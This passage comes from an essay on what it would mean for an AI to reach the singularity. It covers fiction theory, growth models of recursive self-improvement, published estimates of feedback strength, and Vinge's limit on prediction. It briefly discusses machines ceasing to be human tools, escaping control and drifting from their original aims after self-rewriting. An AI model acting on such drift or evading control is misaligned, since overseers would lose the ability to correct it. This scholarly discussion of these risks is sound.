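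Philosophers call this imaginative resistance, and it isn't confined to morality. In an example from Stephen Yablo, a character picks up a maple leaf and the author calls it an oval. An author can put leaves of any shape on a tree, but once the leaf has the jagged outline of a maple leaf, calling it an oval doesn't make it one. Yablo also imagines a monster-truck rally beneath an "awkwardly setting sun". He comments that the author may hold the rally at sunset, but the beauty of the sunset is not up to her. Franzén observes in *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance* that she could change it indirectly, by filling the air with a gas that turns the sky a greenish brown. She can't leave the sky as it is and change only whether it is beautiful.

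Yablo's own explanation doesn't carry over well to the singularity. He thinks that some concepts apply to whatever strikes us in a certain way, and that readers use their own responses even when they judge an imaginary object. *Are There A Posteriori Conceptual Necessities?* explains his view that "cassinis are ovals", a sentence about a family of curves, is a conceptual truth that people cannot know without experience. A maple leaf doesn't look oval to us, so it isn't oval in the story. But whether AI research has become self-reinforcing doesn't depend on how it looks to a reader.

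Weatherson (2004) gives a more general explanation in *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility*. Some claims can be true only because of more basic facts. An act is right, for example, because of what someone did, to whom and why. Weatherson argues that if a story is about those basic facts, the higher-level claim is true in the story only if some of them make it true. "Death on a Freeway" is about what Craig did and why, and none of it would make the shooting right. *Imaginative Resistance Without Conflict* notes that Weatherson found the same pattern in claims about beauty, shape and mental states.

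"Reached the singularity" appears to be a claim of this kind. Two worlds can't differ only in whether it happened. They must also differ in some more basic fact, such as how fast the machines improve. An author who has described those facts has already settled whether there was a singularity, and can't change that just by using the word.

Weatherson follows Gendler in denying that readers balk simply because the claim is impossible. Tang (2019), in *Imaginability and Possibility*, defends the rival hypothesis that conceptual impossibilities, and only those, are unimaginable. The difference hardly matters for the claim that a machine reached the singularity while nothing else changed. If the meaning of "singularity" rules that out, both accounts predict that readers will resist it.

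One reply to the objection is that the reader may lack context. Stock once argued that a claim that seems incoherent in a two-line story can make sense when someone fills in the context. An experienced reader of science fiction, for example, might suspect that a machine that seems unchanged after its singularity is hiding its abilities. Weatherson answers that such stories come with an unstated "That's all". A reader who adds a hidden power that the author never hinted at is making up a different story.

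A better reply comes from a 2018 survey by Kim, Kneer and Stuart, which Franzén discusses. They compared strange value judgements with other claims that people found equally strange. Participants found both about equally hard to imagine, but they were more inclined to deny that the value judgements were true in the fiction. "The machine reached the singularity" is not a value judgement, so readers may accept it from an author where they would reject "Craig did the right thing". Some of this tolerance might come from ignorance, though. Everyone knows what an oval is and can see at once that a maple leaf isn't one, but a reader with only a vague idea of what a singularity is will not notice when the facts in a story contradict the claim that a machine reached one.

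### One machine in three stories

An invented example shows where the theories agree. Three novelists write about Tern, a program that schedules the cranes at a port.

In *The Ferry*, the narrator says that Tern reached the singularity on 9 March, while Ada, one of its engineers, was on her way to her sister's wedding. The rest of the book is about the wedding.

The word "singularity" never appears in *Twelve Weeks*. On 9 March Tern begins to rewrite itself, with no new computers and no human help. The first rewrite takes six weeks. The second is an equally large improvement and takes three weeks, the next takes a week and a half, and so on. The narrator stops after the fifth, when Ada can no longer follow the code.

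*The Crane Years* opens with the same sentence about 9 March as *The Ferry*, but describes the following decade in detail. Tern schedules the same cranes about 2 per cent faster. People write a new version once a year, and each improves on the one before by about the same amount. Experts' forecasts are as accurate as ever, and technology elsewhere advances at its usual pace. The narrator is reliable about everything else and hints at nothing hidden.

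All three philosophers would accept the singularity in *The Ferry*. For Lewis, Tern reached it in every world where someone tells this story as known fact, although what happened at the port varies between those worlds. On Walton's original definition, readers are instructed to imagine it, and they can easily do so because there is so little to imagine. Weatherson's principle doesn't rule it out, since the principle restricts only stories about the more basic facts, and *The Ferry* is about a wedding.

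They would also agree about *Twelve Weeks*, if "singularity" means self-sustaining improvement. Lewis can treat the runaway like Holmes's nostrils, as something true in the story that the narrator never describes in those terms. For Walton it is like the stump in the thicket, because it is there whether or not a reader thinks of the word. On Weatherson's account, the basic facts are enough to make it true in the story. None of this makes Tern's progress infinite. If every rewrite took half as long as the one before, all the rewrites together would never take more than twelve weeks, and the formula would reach a finite-time blow-up on 1 June. But no computer in a world much like ours could finish infinitely many rewrites, so in Lewis's closest worlds something slows Tern down before that date.

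Weatherson would say that Tern did not reach the singularity in *The Crane Years*, because the narrator has supplied the basic facts and they rule it out in all three of the usual senses. Walton's original definition implies that Tern did reach it, because readers of the opening sentence are supposed to imagine a singularity. Walton himself might not have insisted on this. In 1994 he suspected that people cannot imagine certain facts depending on others in ways they believe those facts do not. His change of mind in 2015 also allows him to say that readers are supposed to imagine a singularity but that this does not make it true in the story.

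If the opening sentence contradicts the rest of the book, then on Lewis's account there is no possible world where someone tells the whole story as known fact. For inconsistent fiction, Lewis recommends dividing the text into consistent fragments and counting as true whatever is true in at least one of them. For example, Dr Watson has a single war wound that is sometimes in his shoulder and sometimes in his leg. It is true in the stories that the wound is in his shoulder and true that it is in his leg, but not that he was wounded in both places. Similarly, it would be true that Tern reached the singularity and true that the ten dull years followed, but not that both happened. Lewis had earlier counted only what is true in every fragment. He gave that up because it excludes things the author states outright, which here would include the singularity.

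The later method supports the view that the story decides, but only under a severe restriction: readers may say that Tern reached the singularity as long as they never combine this with anything else they know about Tern. Weatherson's verdict seems better for this book, because the two passages about Watson's wound carry equal weight, whereas in *The Crane Years* one sentence conflicts with hundreds of pages. On the philosopher Bradford Skow's account of imaginative resistance, the details of a story can be such strong evidence against a narrator's claim that readers stop trusting the author about it. Most readers of *The Crane Years* would probably conclude that the narrator had used the wrong word.

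### When a story gives the word its own sense

A defender can reply that the narrator used the right word in a new sense, as authors are free to do. A reader of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" can accept that it was brillig without knowing what "brillig" means. Later in *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty explains that it means four o'clock in the afternoon, when people begin broiling things for dinner, and the reader learns only then what was true in the poem all along.

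What a sentence means is therefore a separate question from whether it is true in the story. *The Ferry* has a milder form of the problem with "brillig". The word "singularity" has three established senses, apart from any that films have added, and nothing in the book shows which one is meant. The author could have made the sentence true in any of them, so there is no reason to deny it, but a reader who accepts it learns very little about Tern. In *The Crane Years*, by contrast, the sentence has a clear enough meaning in each established sense but is false in all of them, so the novelist has to supply another sense to make it true.

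Using the word once for an odd event won't do this, because readers couldn't tell it from a mistake. They must learn enough to tell what would count as a singularity and what wouldn't. Suppose the novelist adds that, under the port's rules, a program takes legal control of the cranes after a thousand days without an accident, and that the dockers call this day "the singularity". A program at the next port drops a container on day 950 and has to start again, and the dockers agree that it has not reached the singularity. The word now involves a quantity (days without an accident), a critical value (a thousand) and something that can cross it (a single program). Tern crosses it on 9 March, and the opening sentence is true. The novelist could even leave the rule unexplained, as long as the dockers used the word consistently and readers could work out the rule from the two cases.

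The new sense also depends on basic facts. If the novelist also wrote that Tern dropped a container on day 990, the sentence would be false again, for the reason Weatherson gives. The new sense doesn't have the same consequences as the old ones. A thousand safe days give us no reason to think that Tern will design a better version of itself, or that no one can now foresee the future. If the dockers fled the city on the morning of day 1,000, readers could reasonably ask why.

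## The view that the threshold is self-sustaining improvement

The dockers' rule has a quantity, a critical value and something that can cross it, but little changes at the port on day 1,000. Good and his successors describe a threshold with the same parts and far larger consequences. The quantity is the strength of the feedback through which better AI produces better AI, and the critical value is the point where improvement becomes self-sustaining. There is a good case that an AI in a story that passes this point has crossed a real threshold, whatever the author calls it.

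### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good wrote that once an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. The machine might design a slightly better successor, and the next improvement might be so hard that it took the successor twice as long. The machines would keep improving, but too slowly to be called an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's sentence and reply that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if one part of the process holds up the rest.

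Chalmers restated the argument in 2010 with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as people, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++, so there will be AI++. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, provided that nothing prevents them.

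He supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The second premise relies on an "extendible method", his term for one that people can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level minds, but it isn't extendible because doing it more carefully doesn't produce superhuman ones. Machine learning seems extendible, since researchers have improved its results for years by refining it.

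Most of the difficulty is in the third premise. If people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it should also be better at building machines, so it can build one that is more intelligent still, and so on up to AI++. Chalmers assumes here that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. But suppose the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, the second is 5 per cent more intelligent than the first, the third is 2.5 per cent more intelligent than the second, and so on. Each machine improves on its maker, but no machine in the series is more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the people who built the first one.

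Chalmers's defeaters are events that would stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. A disaster might destroy the civilisation doing the work, people or machines might not want to continue, or someone might actively prevent them. As a small example of prevention, Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least twenty American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Chalmers treats diminishing returns separately because they would make a premise false, whereas a defeater only keeps anyone from acting on it.

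Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is about how intelligent machines will become and implies little about acceleration. If each generation were 10 per cent better than the last and took a year to build, ability would double about every seven years. Machines could reach AI++ at that steady percentage rate. For the rate to rise, the generations would have to get shorter or the improvements larger.

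### A growth law with a critical value

A simple equation shows what speeding up requires. Let A be how good an AI is at AI research, starting at 1, and let it grow at a rate that depends on A itself:

dA/dt = A^p

The exponent p measures how strongly a gain in ability feeds back into further gains. Three values of p are enough to show the pattern.

| p | A at t = 1 | A at t = 1.9 | A at t = 10 | Percentage growth rate |
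|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 | falls |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 | stays the same |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | none, as A reaches infinity at t = 2 | rises |

The rows are calculated from (1 + t/2)² for p = 0.5, the exponential e^t for p = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)² for p = 1.5. The last formula has a finite-time blow-up at t = 2, like that of 1/x at x = 0.

The percentage growth rate is dA/dt divided by A, which equals A^(p−1). As A rises, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1. Each doubling therefore takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before when p = 0.5, and about 0.7 times as long when p = 1.5. In the second case, infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time. Tern's rewrites in *Twelve Weeks* follow the same pattern, and if each rewrite doubled its ability, its p would be 2.

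So the exponent p has a real critical value at 1, where behaviour changes in kind, but no value of A is special in the same way. A machine that becomes a thousand times better at research has not crossed this threshold if p was 0.5 throughout.

Growth just below the critical value is hard to tell apart from growth just above it. At t = 10, A is about 13,800 with p = 0.99 and about 37,600 with p = 1.01. The second curve will reach infinity at t = 100 and the first never will, but a person with slightly noisy measurements could easily mistake either for an exponential.

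Improvement can also continue below the threshold. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, a reaction with a multiplication factor of 0.9 dies out, whereas A keeps growing forever with p = 0.5. Research differs from the chain reaction because existing AI systems keep producing improvements whether or not last month's discovery made them any better.

### Where the exponent comes from

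To connect p to actual research, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adapt a standard equation from the economics of innovation. They imagine an AI company that has replaced all its researchers with AI and has a fixed amount of computing hardware, so only the software can improve.

The equation's first parameter, λ (lambda), describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. With λ = 0.6, they would be only about 1.5 times as fast, because some would duplicate others' work. The second parameter, β (beta), describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each time the software doubles in efficiency, the percentage growth rate produced by the same research effort falls by a factor of 2^β, or about 16 per cent if β = 0.25.

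If AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency, A, lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines. The extra researchers multiply the growth rate of A by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of the remaining problems divides it by 2^β. So dA/dt is proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), and the exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

Feedback strength, r, is the ratio λ/β, so its critical value is also 1. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r from historical data on efficiency and effort, without knowing λ or β separately.

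Davidson and Houlden add that researchers need experiments as well as thought. They give thinking a weight of α (alpha) and experiments the rest. The fixed hardware limits the number of experiments, so λα replaces λ, and r becomes λα/β. Their median assumptions are about 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 1.2 for r, which imply that β is 0.25. Under these assumptions, a doubling of software raises the growth rate by 23 per cent through extra thinking and cuts it by 16 per cent through harder problems, so the next doubling is about 3.5 per cent faster, and p is 1.05.

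Fully automating AI research is different from crossing this threshold. Davidson and Houlden suppose that thirty AI systems, each thinking at thirty times human speed, replace each human researcher. Their median guess is that software progress would immediately become eight times as fast. If r were 0.8, the company would still get this eightfold jump, but progress would then gradually slow down. A story in which AIs take over a laboratory and astonish everybody within days might therefore involve no crossing.

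### Estimates on both sides of the line

In an earlier 2025 Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that r could be high enough for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden try to estimate how much it would accelerate. The best data they know of are on computer vision and come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Each time the number of researchers doubled, the efficiency of training vision systems doubled about 1.4 times.

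They adjust this figure in several steps to reach their own estimate. More efficient training also lets a company train a more capable system, so they double 1.4 to 2.8. Improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting and fine-tuning, raise it to about 4. They then reduce it to 3, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for experiments, which the AI researchers in the scenario would not have. Past researchers could also look for easy discoveries each time larger machines became available. When OpenAI measured progress in a way that partly allows for this, efficiency had doubled every 16 months instead of every 9, so they lower the estimate to 1.7. Finally, they expect returns to get worse as the software approaches its limits, so they lower it to 1.2.

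They give a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first, at about 60 per cent, which is roughly the share of the range above 1 on their logarithmic scale. A small change to one step can move the median to 1, the threshold for acceleration. For the first adjustment they chose a factor of 2, based on evidence for 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With 1.7 and the same later adjustments, r is about 1.0.

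Their best-known result is an estimated 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year. This estimate depends less on r than one might expect. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so an eightfold speed-up in software alone would produce four years of overall progress in one, even if r were exactly 1 and nothing accelerated after the initial jump. Ten years of progress in one would require r to stay high for longer, and they put the chance of that at about 20 per cent.

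Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* they report that their estimates fall on both sides of 1 and that the available measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* worried that its formal presentation would make crude estimates look like real evidence. Davidson and Houlden do call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but the equations can make that easy to forget.

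Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, ask instead whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do much of the research. In their model, it is strong enough if the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is the growth in algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth in research inputs, which they put at 1 because both have roughly tripled every year. The second is the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities, which is about 6.5 on the scale they derive from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The third is the increase in research productivity from one more point on that index. They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculate the value needed to reach the threshold, which is about 15 per cent per point.

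For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at Anthropic's Claude models, which gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, which makes the product of the three quantities roughly 0.6. To reach the critical value, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they also believe the gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out a crossing soon.

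This conclusion is also sensitive to its inputs. Their survey of the evidence includes an estimate by Ho that algorithms have been improving tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the required gain falls to about 7 per cent per point, so 9 per cent is enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by AI coding systems rose a hundredfold over six months. Research effort has therefore probably grown faster than they assume too, which would push the required gain back up.

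Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 and Cunningham and colleagues' 0.6 can both be right, because the first is for a future company where AI does all the research and the second describes recent years. The feedback could be too weak now and become strong enough as AI takes over more of the work. Both estimates depend heavily on guesses, and neither is far enough from 1 to show clearly whether improvement would sustain itself.

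### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind these arguments lack support. He holds that the claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people needs strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom do not provide it. He also gives reasons to expect growth to slow.

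Good ideas get harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Economists have found this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required an ever larger research effort. There are signs of it in AI research too. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples, and notes that several prominent researchers think such agents have so far reached only the low-hanging fruit.

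The reply is that everyone in this debate already accepts that ideas get harder to find. In the growth law, this means that β is greater than zero, but acceleration requires only that β be less than λ (or λα, if experiments count). The loop is also supposed to supply the ever larger research effort needed, because better software means more AI researchers. Thorstad's evidence from other industries still matters, because it suggests that β is usually large. Davidson and Houlden agree that returns fall more steeply in most fields than they have in software, so they lower their estimate from 1.7 to 1.2. Whether software will stay an exception is an open question that Good's argument does not resolve.

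Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. A process with several essential parts can go only as fast as the part that improves least. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple version in which the cost of building an AI is the sum of the costs of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If each accounts for half the cost, making one free only halves the total. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, which they call a growth spurt. In AI research, the obvious candidates for the slow part are experiments that can't be sped up.

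Davidson and Houlden's model does account for the need for experiments. In their scenario, the amount of thinking increases by a factor of 900, but progress speeds up by a factor of only eight. They also cite interviews by the *AI 2027* forecasters, in which AI researchers expected a 90 per cent cut in computing power to slow their progress by only 40 per cent. But the model assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing experiments, though it takes more and more thinking to replace each one. If some experiments are indispensable, progress has a maximum speed, however much thinking is done. In 2025 Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive. This is probably the most important disagreement about r, and experiments inside AI companies could do a lot to settle it.

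Another reply is that a successful AI can pay for its own hardware. Better systems bring in revenue, which buys chips for more experiments, so the new hardware is part of the feedback rather than an outside addition. This would ease the bottleneck, but only as fast as chip factories and power stations can be built. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loops that run through the economy to be slower than the one through software.

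His third reason is that hardware has physical limits. Transistors can't shrink forever, and faster hardware takes more energy and more expensive factories. No real quantity reaches infinity, so the table's p = 1.5 row must stop describing the world before t = 2. Chalmers can reply that he needs only AI++, and that there is little reason to think human brains are near the upper limit of intelligence. The software argument doesn't need better hardware, although software has limits of its own.

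Davidson and Houlden guess that the first AI able to replace all researchers would be between a million and ten million billion times less efficient than the best possible software. In a toy calculation, they assume that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 arithmetical operations and that training such an AI takes 10^28, so the AI would learn 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. They then argue that people are themselves far from ideal learners, since an expert, for example, spends only a small part of each day studying anything relevant. They admit to a fair amount of guesswork. In their model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency until it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, so the limits begin to slow progress long before the software reaches them.

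Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady, roughly linear improvement in performance, for instance in chess. How much this shows depends on the scale, since we can't judge whether a 100-point rise in a chess rating is large without knowing what it allows the player to do. Chalmers has a similar difficulty, because a "10 per cent increase in intelligence" means little without an agreed unit. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem because the unit of capability cancels out of their calculation. Their result depends only on how much a gain in algorithms adds to the research that produces the next gain.

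Thorstad has good grounds for rejecting Good's "unquestionably", but his objections are reasons to think that r is low or will fall, and they would make little sense if there were no critical value for r to fall below. They also have less force against a story than against a forecast, because a novelist can describe a world where improvements stay easy to find and experiments take no time. The feedback in that world is above the critical value even if the feedback in ours never reaches it.

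### What has crossed

Feedback strength, like criticality in uranium, is a property of the whole research process rather than of any one part. The parameter β depends on how hard the remaining discoveries are, α depends on how much of the work requires experiments, and λ depends on how well many researchers can work in parallel.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a number for such a process, also with a critical value of 1. It is the boost that better AI could give to research, multiplied by the fraction of that boost that survives development and divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. If the possible boost is twice that rate, a laboratory that loses 60 per cent of the boost through slow reviews and failed tests has a value of 0.8, while one that loses 40 per cent has a value of 1.2.

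Burtsev shows that a group of organisations can be above the critical value even when each is below it. For example, suppose that each improvement at a laboratory leads to 0.7 of an improvement there and 0.4 at its only rival, and that the same is true at the rival. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but each improvement leads to 1.1 more across the two laboratories. If they stopped reading each other's papers, the pair would drop back below 1, even if their machines stayed the same.

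*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's idea doesn't require a program that rewrites itself. Laboratories have begun to measure the share of work done by AI, but growth in that share doesn't by itself show that the feedback is sustained.

A single machine counts as crossing only if it makes up the whole process. Tern does in *Twelve Weeks*, because it designs every successor itself with no human help and no new computers. In *her*, Samantha writes her upgrade together with other operating systems, so if anything crossed, it was the group. Prime Intellect works alone when it extends itself into the crystal and becomes nearly ten times as powerful, but a single extension can't show whether the feedback is above the critical value. To tell, a reader would need to know whether the next tenfold gain took more or less time than the first. Skynet's "geometric rate" of learning,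 taken literally, puts it exactly at the critical value, p = 1.

Crossing the threshold also doesn't make a machine superintelligent, because r describes how progress changes, while superintelligence is a level of ability. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, each doubling of software takes about 3.4 per cent less time than the one before. If r stayed constant, software would have to become a million times as efficient before the doubling time halved. Burtsev adds that the feedback can't act faster than new systems come into use. If each gain leads to 1.2 gains in the next system and each system takes six months to develop, the effect of an improvement takes nearly two years to double, however quickly the researchers think.

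A process might therefore cross the line and then fall back below it before any machine surpassed people in most fields. Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to cross without superintelligence, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms but progresses much less at everything else. Machines could also become superintelligent without a crossing. With p = 0.5, A still reaches 10,000, but not until t = 198.

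Even in *Twelve Weeks*, where the feedback is above the critical value from the start, Tern is no more capable on the evening of 9 March than it was that morning, because the first rewrite won't be ready for another six weeks.

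## The view that the threshold is a limit on prediction

In *Twelve Weeks*, Ada can follow Tern's code until the fifth rewrite, in late May. That rewrite could be the crossing by Vinge's standard, which places the threshold at the limit on prediction, but it isn't special by Good's.

### Vinge's argument

People often forecast by putting themselves in someone else's place. To guess what engineers will build next, a person can ask what she would try in their job, and this works fairly well because engineers have minds like hers. Vinge thought this method would fail once the inventors were superhuman. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said that "the creative impetus would not be from us", so the result would be "in some sense unknowable". Asking what the machine's owners wanted wouldn't help much either. Vinge argued in 1993 that Good's ultraintelligent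 machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge also argued from speed. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each possibility in the real world. People can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected machines to run these mental simulations much faster still, making the future as different from our past as we are from the lower animals.

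Vinge's essay distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in some way deeper than speed. At a million times human speed, a weakly superhuman machine would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. A person with enough time could still check its reasoning, so forecasts would fail mainly because they came too late. More time might not be enough to check the reasoning of a strongly superhuman mind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

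Vinge was inconsistent about how much people could predict beyond the threshold. In a remark that the writer Kevin Kelly quoted and Elon University reproduces, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Yet in his 1993 essay he predicted some of what would follow, including very high-bandwidth networks and minds that could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and he thought human extinction was possible. These predictions fit better with a weaker claim, that people might foresee some broad features of that world but few of its details.

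### Past the limit for whom?

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in any field too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its builders therefore had to give up the ability to predict its play.

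Arbital adds an important qualification, "without machine aid". Suppose two spectators of equal skill watch Deep Blue play, and one has a stronger chess program on her laptop. She can anticipate many moves that surprise the other spectator, so Deep Blue is past the limit for him but much less clearly past it for her. If she lends him the laptop, he can anticipate those moves too, even though Deep Blue hasn't changed.

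A reader commenting on the Arbital page objects that anyone could work out Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations with pen and paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who examined one a second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search, so the prediction would be correct but too late to be useful. The objection does show that whether the moves are unpredictable depends on the time and tools available to the person predicting them.

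The limit also depends on what is being predicted. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) considers a novice playing a powerful chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but can imagine what it might do in the wider world, and knows, for instance, that it won't reach out and upset the board.

Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence include people, so some of the forecasters would become more intelligent too. They might foresee quite well what baffled other people. Vinge thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building a pure AI, and that the growth of the internet might bring the Singularity first. One of his informal reviewers worried that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite".

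So "Tern passed the limit in May" is incomplete without the name of whoever can no longer predict Tern. Tern may have passed the limit for Ada while a program at another port still predicts its schedules easily. It could even pass the limit for a whole company without doing anything new, if the one engineer who understood it retired.

### Dating a crossing

The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* gives Bostrom's black-hole comparison more fully, from remarks he made to Business Insider. Someone who falls into a black hole will at some point "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off forever from the rest of the universe, but to the traveller "everything still seems the same as before". If the comparison holds, no one can announce the crossing on the day it happens, because people should expect the day to feel ordinary whether or not they have crossed.

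The comparison is a little too pessimistic, because forecasters, unlike the traveller, can keep records and see how often they were right. But they can't tell whether a forecast was wrong until its date arrives. If experts lose the ability in 2030 to predict five years ahead, their five-year forecasts from that year won't show it until 2035, and even then they would need many failures to rule out bad luck.

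There may also be no single date for the threshold, because forecasts for next month could stay reliable long after forecasts for the next decade had become worthless. Vinge described something like this among science fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future". At first they could place the unknowable millions of years away, and galactic empires seemed to need posthuman minds. Later, even interplanetary empires seemed to need them. He also thought that radical ideas now took about eighteen months to become familiar instead of decades, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

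On this view, the quantity that crosses the threshold is how far ahead people can predict, and it shrinks. It isn't obvious that any value above zero marks the threshold. Anyone dating a crossing could probably give only a period, in hindsight, for a specified group of forecasters and kind of forecast.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote in June of that year, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and added that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. He predicted that systems able to find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and new kinds of robot perhaps in 2027. He more likely meant that there was no going back, since nothing that crosses an event horizon can return, than that the future had become unpredictable. If he had meant the latter, he would have had no basis for his forecasts.

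Prediction and control are easy to confuse, but people can have one without the other. They can forecast the path of a hurricane they can't stop, and they can switch off a chess program whose next move they can't guess. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* mentions both when it describes a point beyond which people can no longer "predict or control" technology.

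### Who wins, if not how

Chess also shows what is wrong with the strong claim that a superior mind makes the future absolutely unpredictable. The main refinement of Vinge's idea, associated with Yudkowsky, is called *Vingean uncertainty*, after its best-known account. As a program gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. Under the chess rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent on average, and one rated 800 points above about 99 per cent.

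You can predict the outcome of a game without knowing the moves that lead to it. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this by inventing a second player, RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make. If you have no idea, you might give each of twenty legal moves 5 per cent. RandomBlue then picks its move at random with those probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

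If Deep Blue makes a move you thought was bad, the move is probably better than you realized, whereas the same move from RandomBlue has probably gained you a piece. The probabilities you assign to single moves don't capture your knowledge that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win and is good at it. If you had a one in twenty chance of guessing each move, your chance of guessing forty in a row would be about one in 10^52, but you could still safely bet that Deep Blue would win.

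Some things remain predictable even when nobody knows what a machine wants. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could infer that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. In a few very simple games, such as noughts and crosses, a superior mind has no room to surprise anyone because a careful child can already play perfectly. One post in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* notes that some creatures survive alongside people, often at our expense, with only a crude model of human behaviour. It suggests that we might be like ants beside the new minds and still draw some simple conclusions about what they will do.

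How much this helps depends on how closely the world resembles chess. A chess program has a known aim, and the rules allow only three results. Ada can't follow Tern's code after the fifth rewrite, but she can expect ships to leave the port sooner, provided that Tern still wants what it wanted in March. If the rewrites have changed its aim, she can predict from its skill only that it will get something, which may be something she has no word for. Skill is also little help in predicting a contest between two superhuman programs, because a weak player watching them can predict neither the moves nor the winner. A future with several such minds in competition might be just as unpredictable to everyone else.

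Under Vingean uncertainty, we can therefore still predict a fair amount in a world with one dominant mind whose aims we know, but much less in other worlds. The strong Event Horizon claim goes too far, but a serious limit on prediction remains, because aims are what people would most want to be sure of.

### The medieval farmer

A sceptic may say that the future has always been unpredictable. A farmer in 1300 could not have foreseen the steam engine, let alone the internet. If unforeseeable change is enough to make a singularity, then history has had many of them, and Pierre's date of 1969 in *Accelerando* is defensible.

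Defenders reply that the new opacity would differ in kind. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* attributes to Vinge the idea that posthuman technology would be as unknowable to us as our civilisation is to a goldfish. If the farmer arrived in the present, someone could tell him that the internet carries letters in an instant and lets anybody read a copy of almost any book. He would have many questions, but once given the information he lacked, he would understand a good deal by the end of the week. Explanation wouldn't help a goldfish, because it lacks the capacity to use the information.

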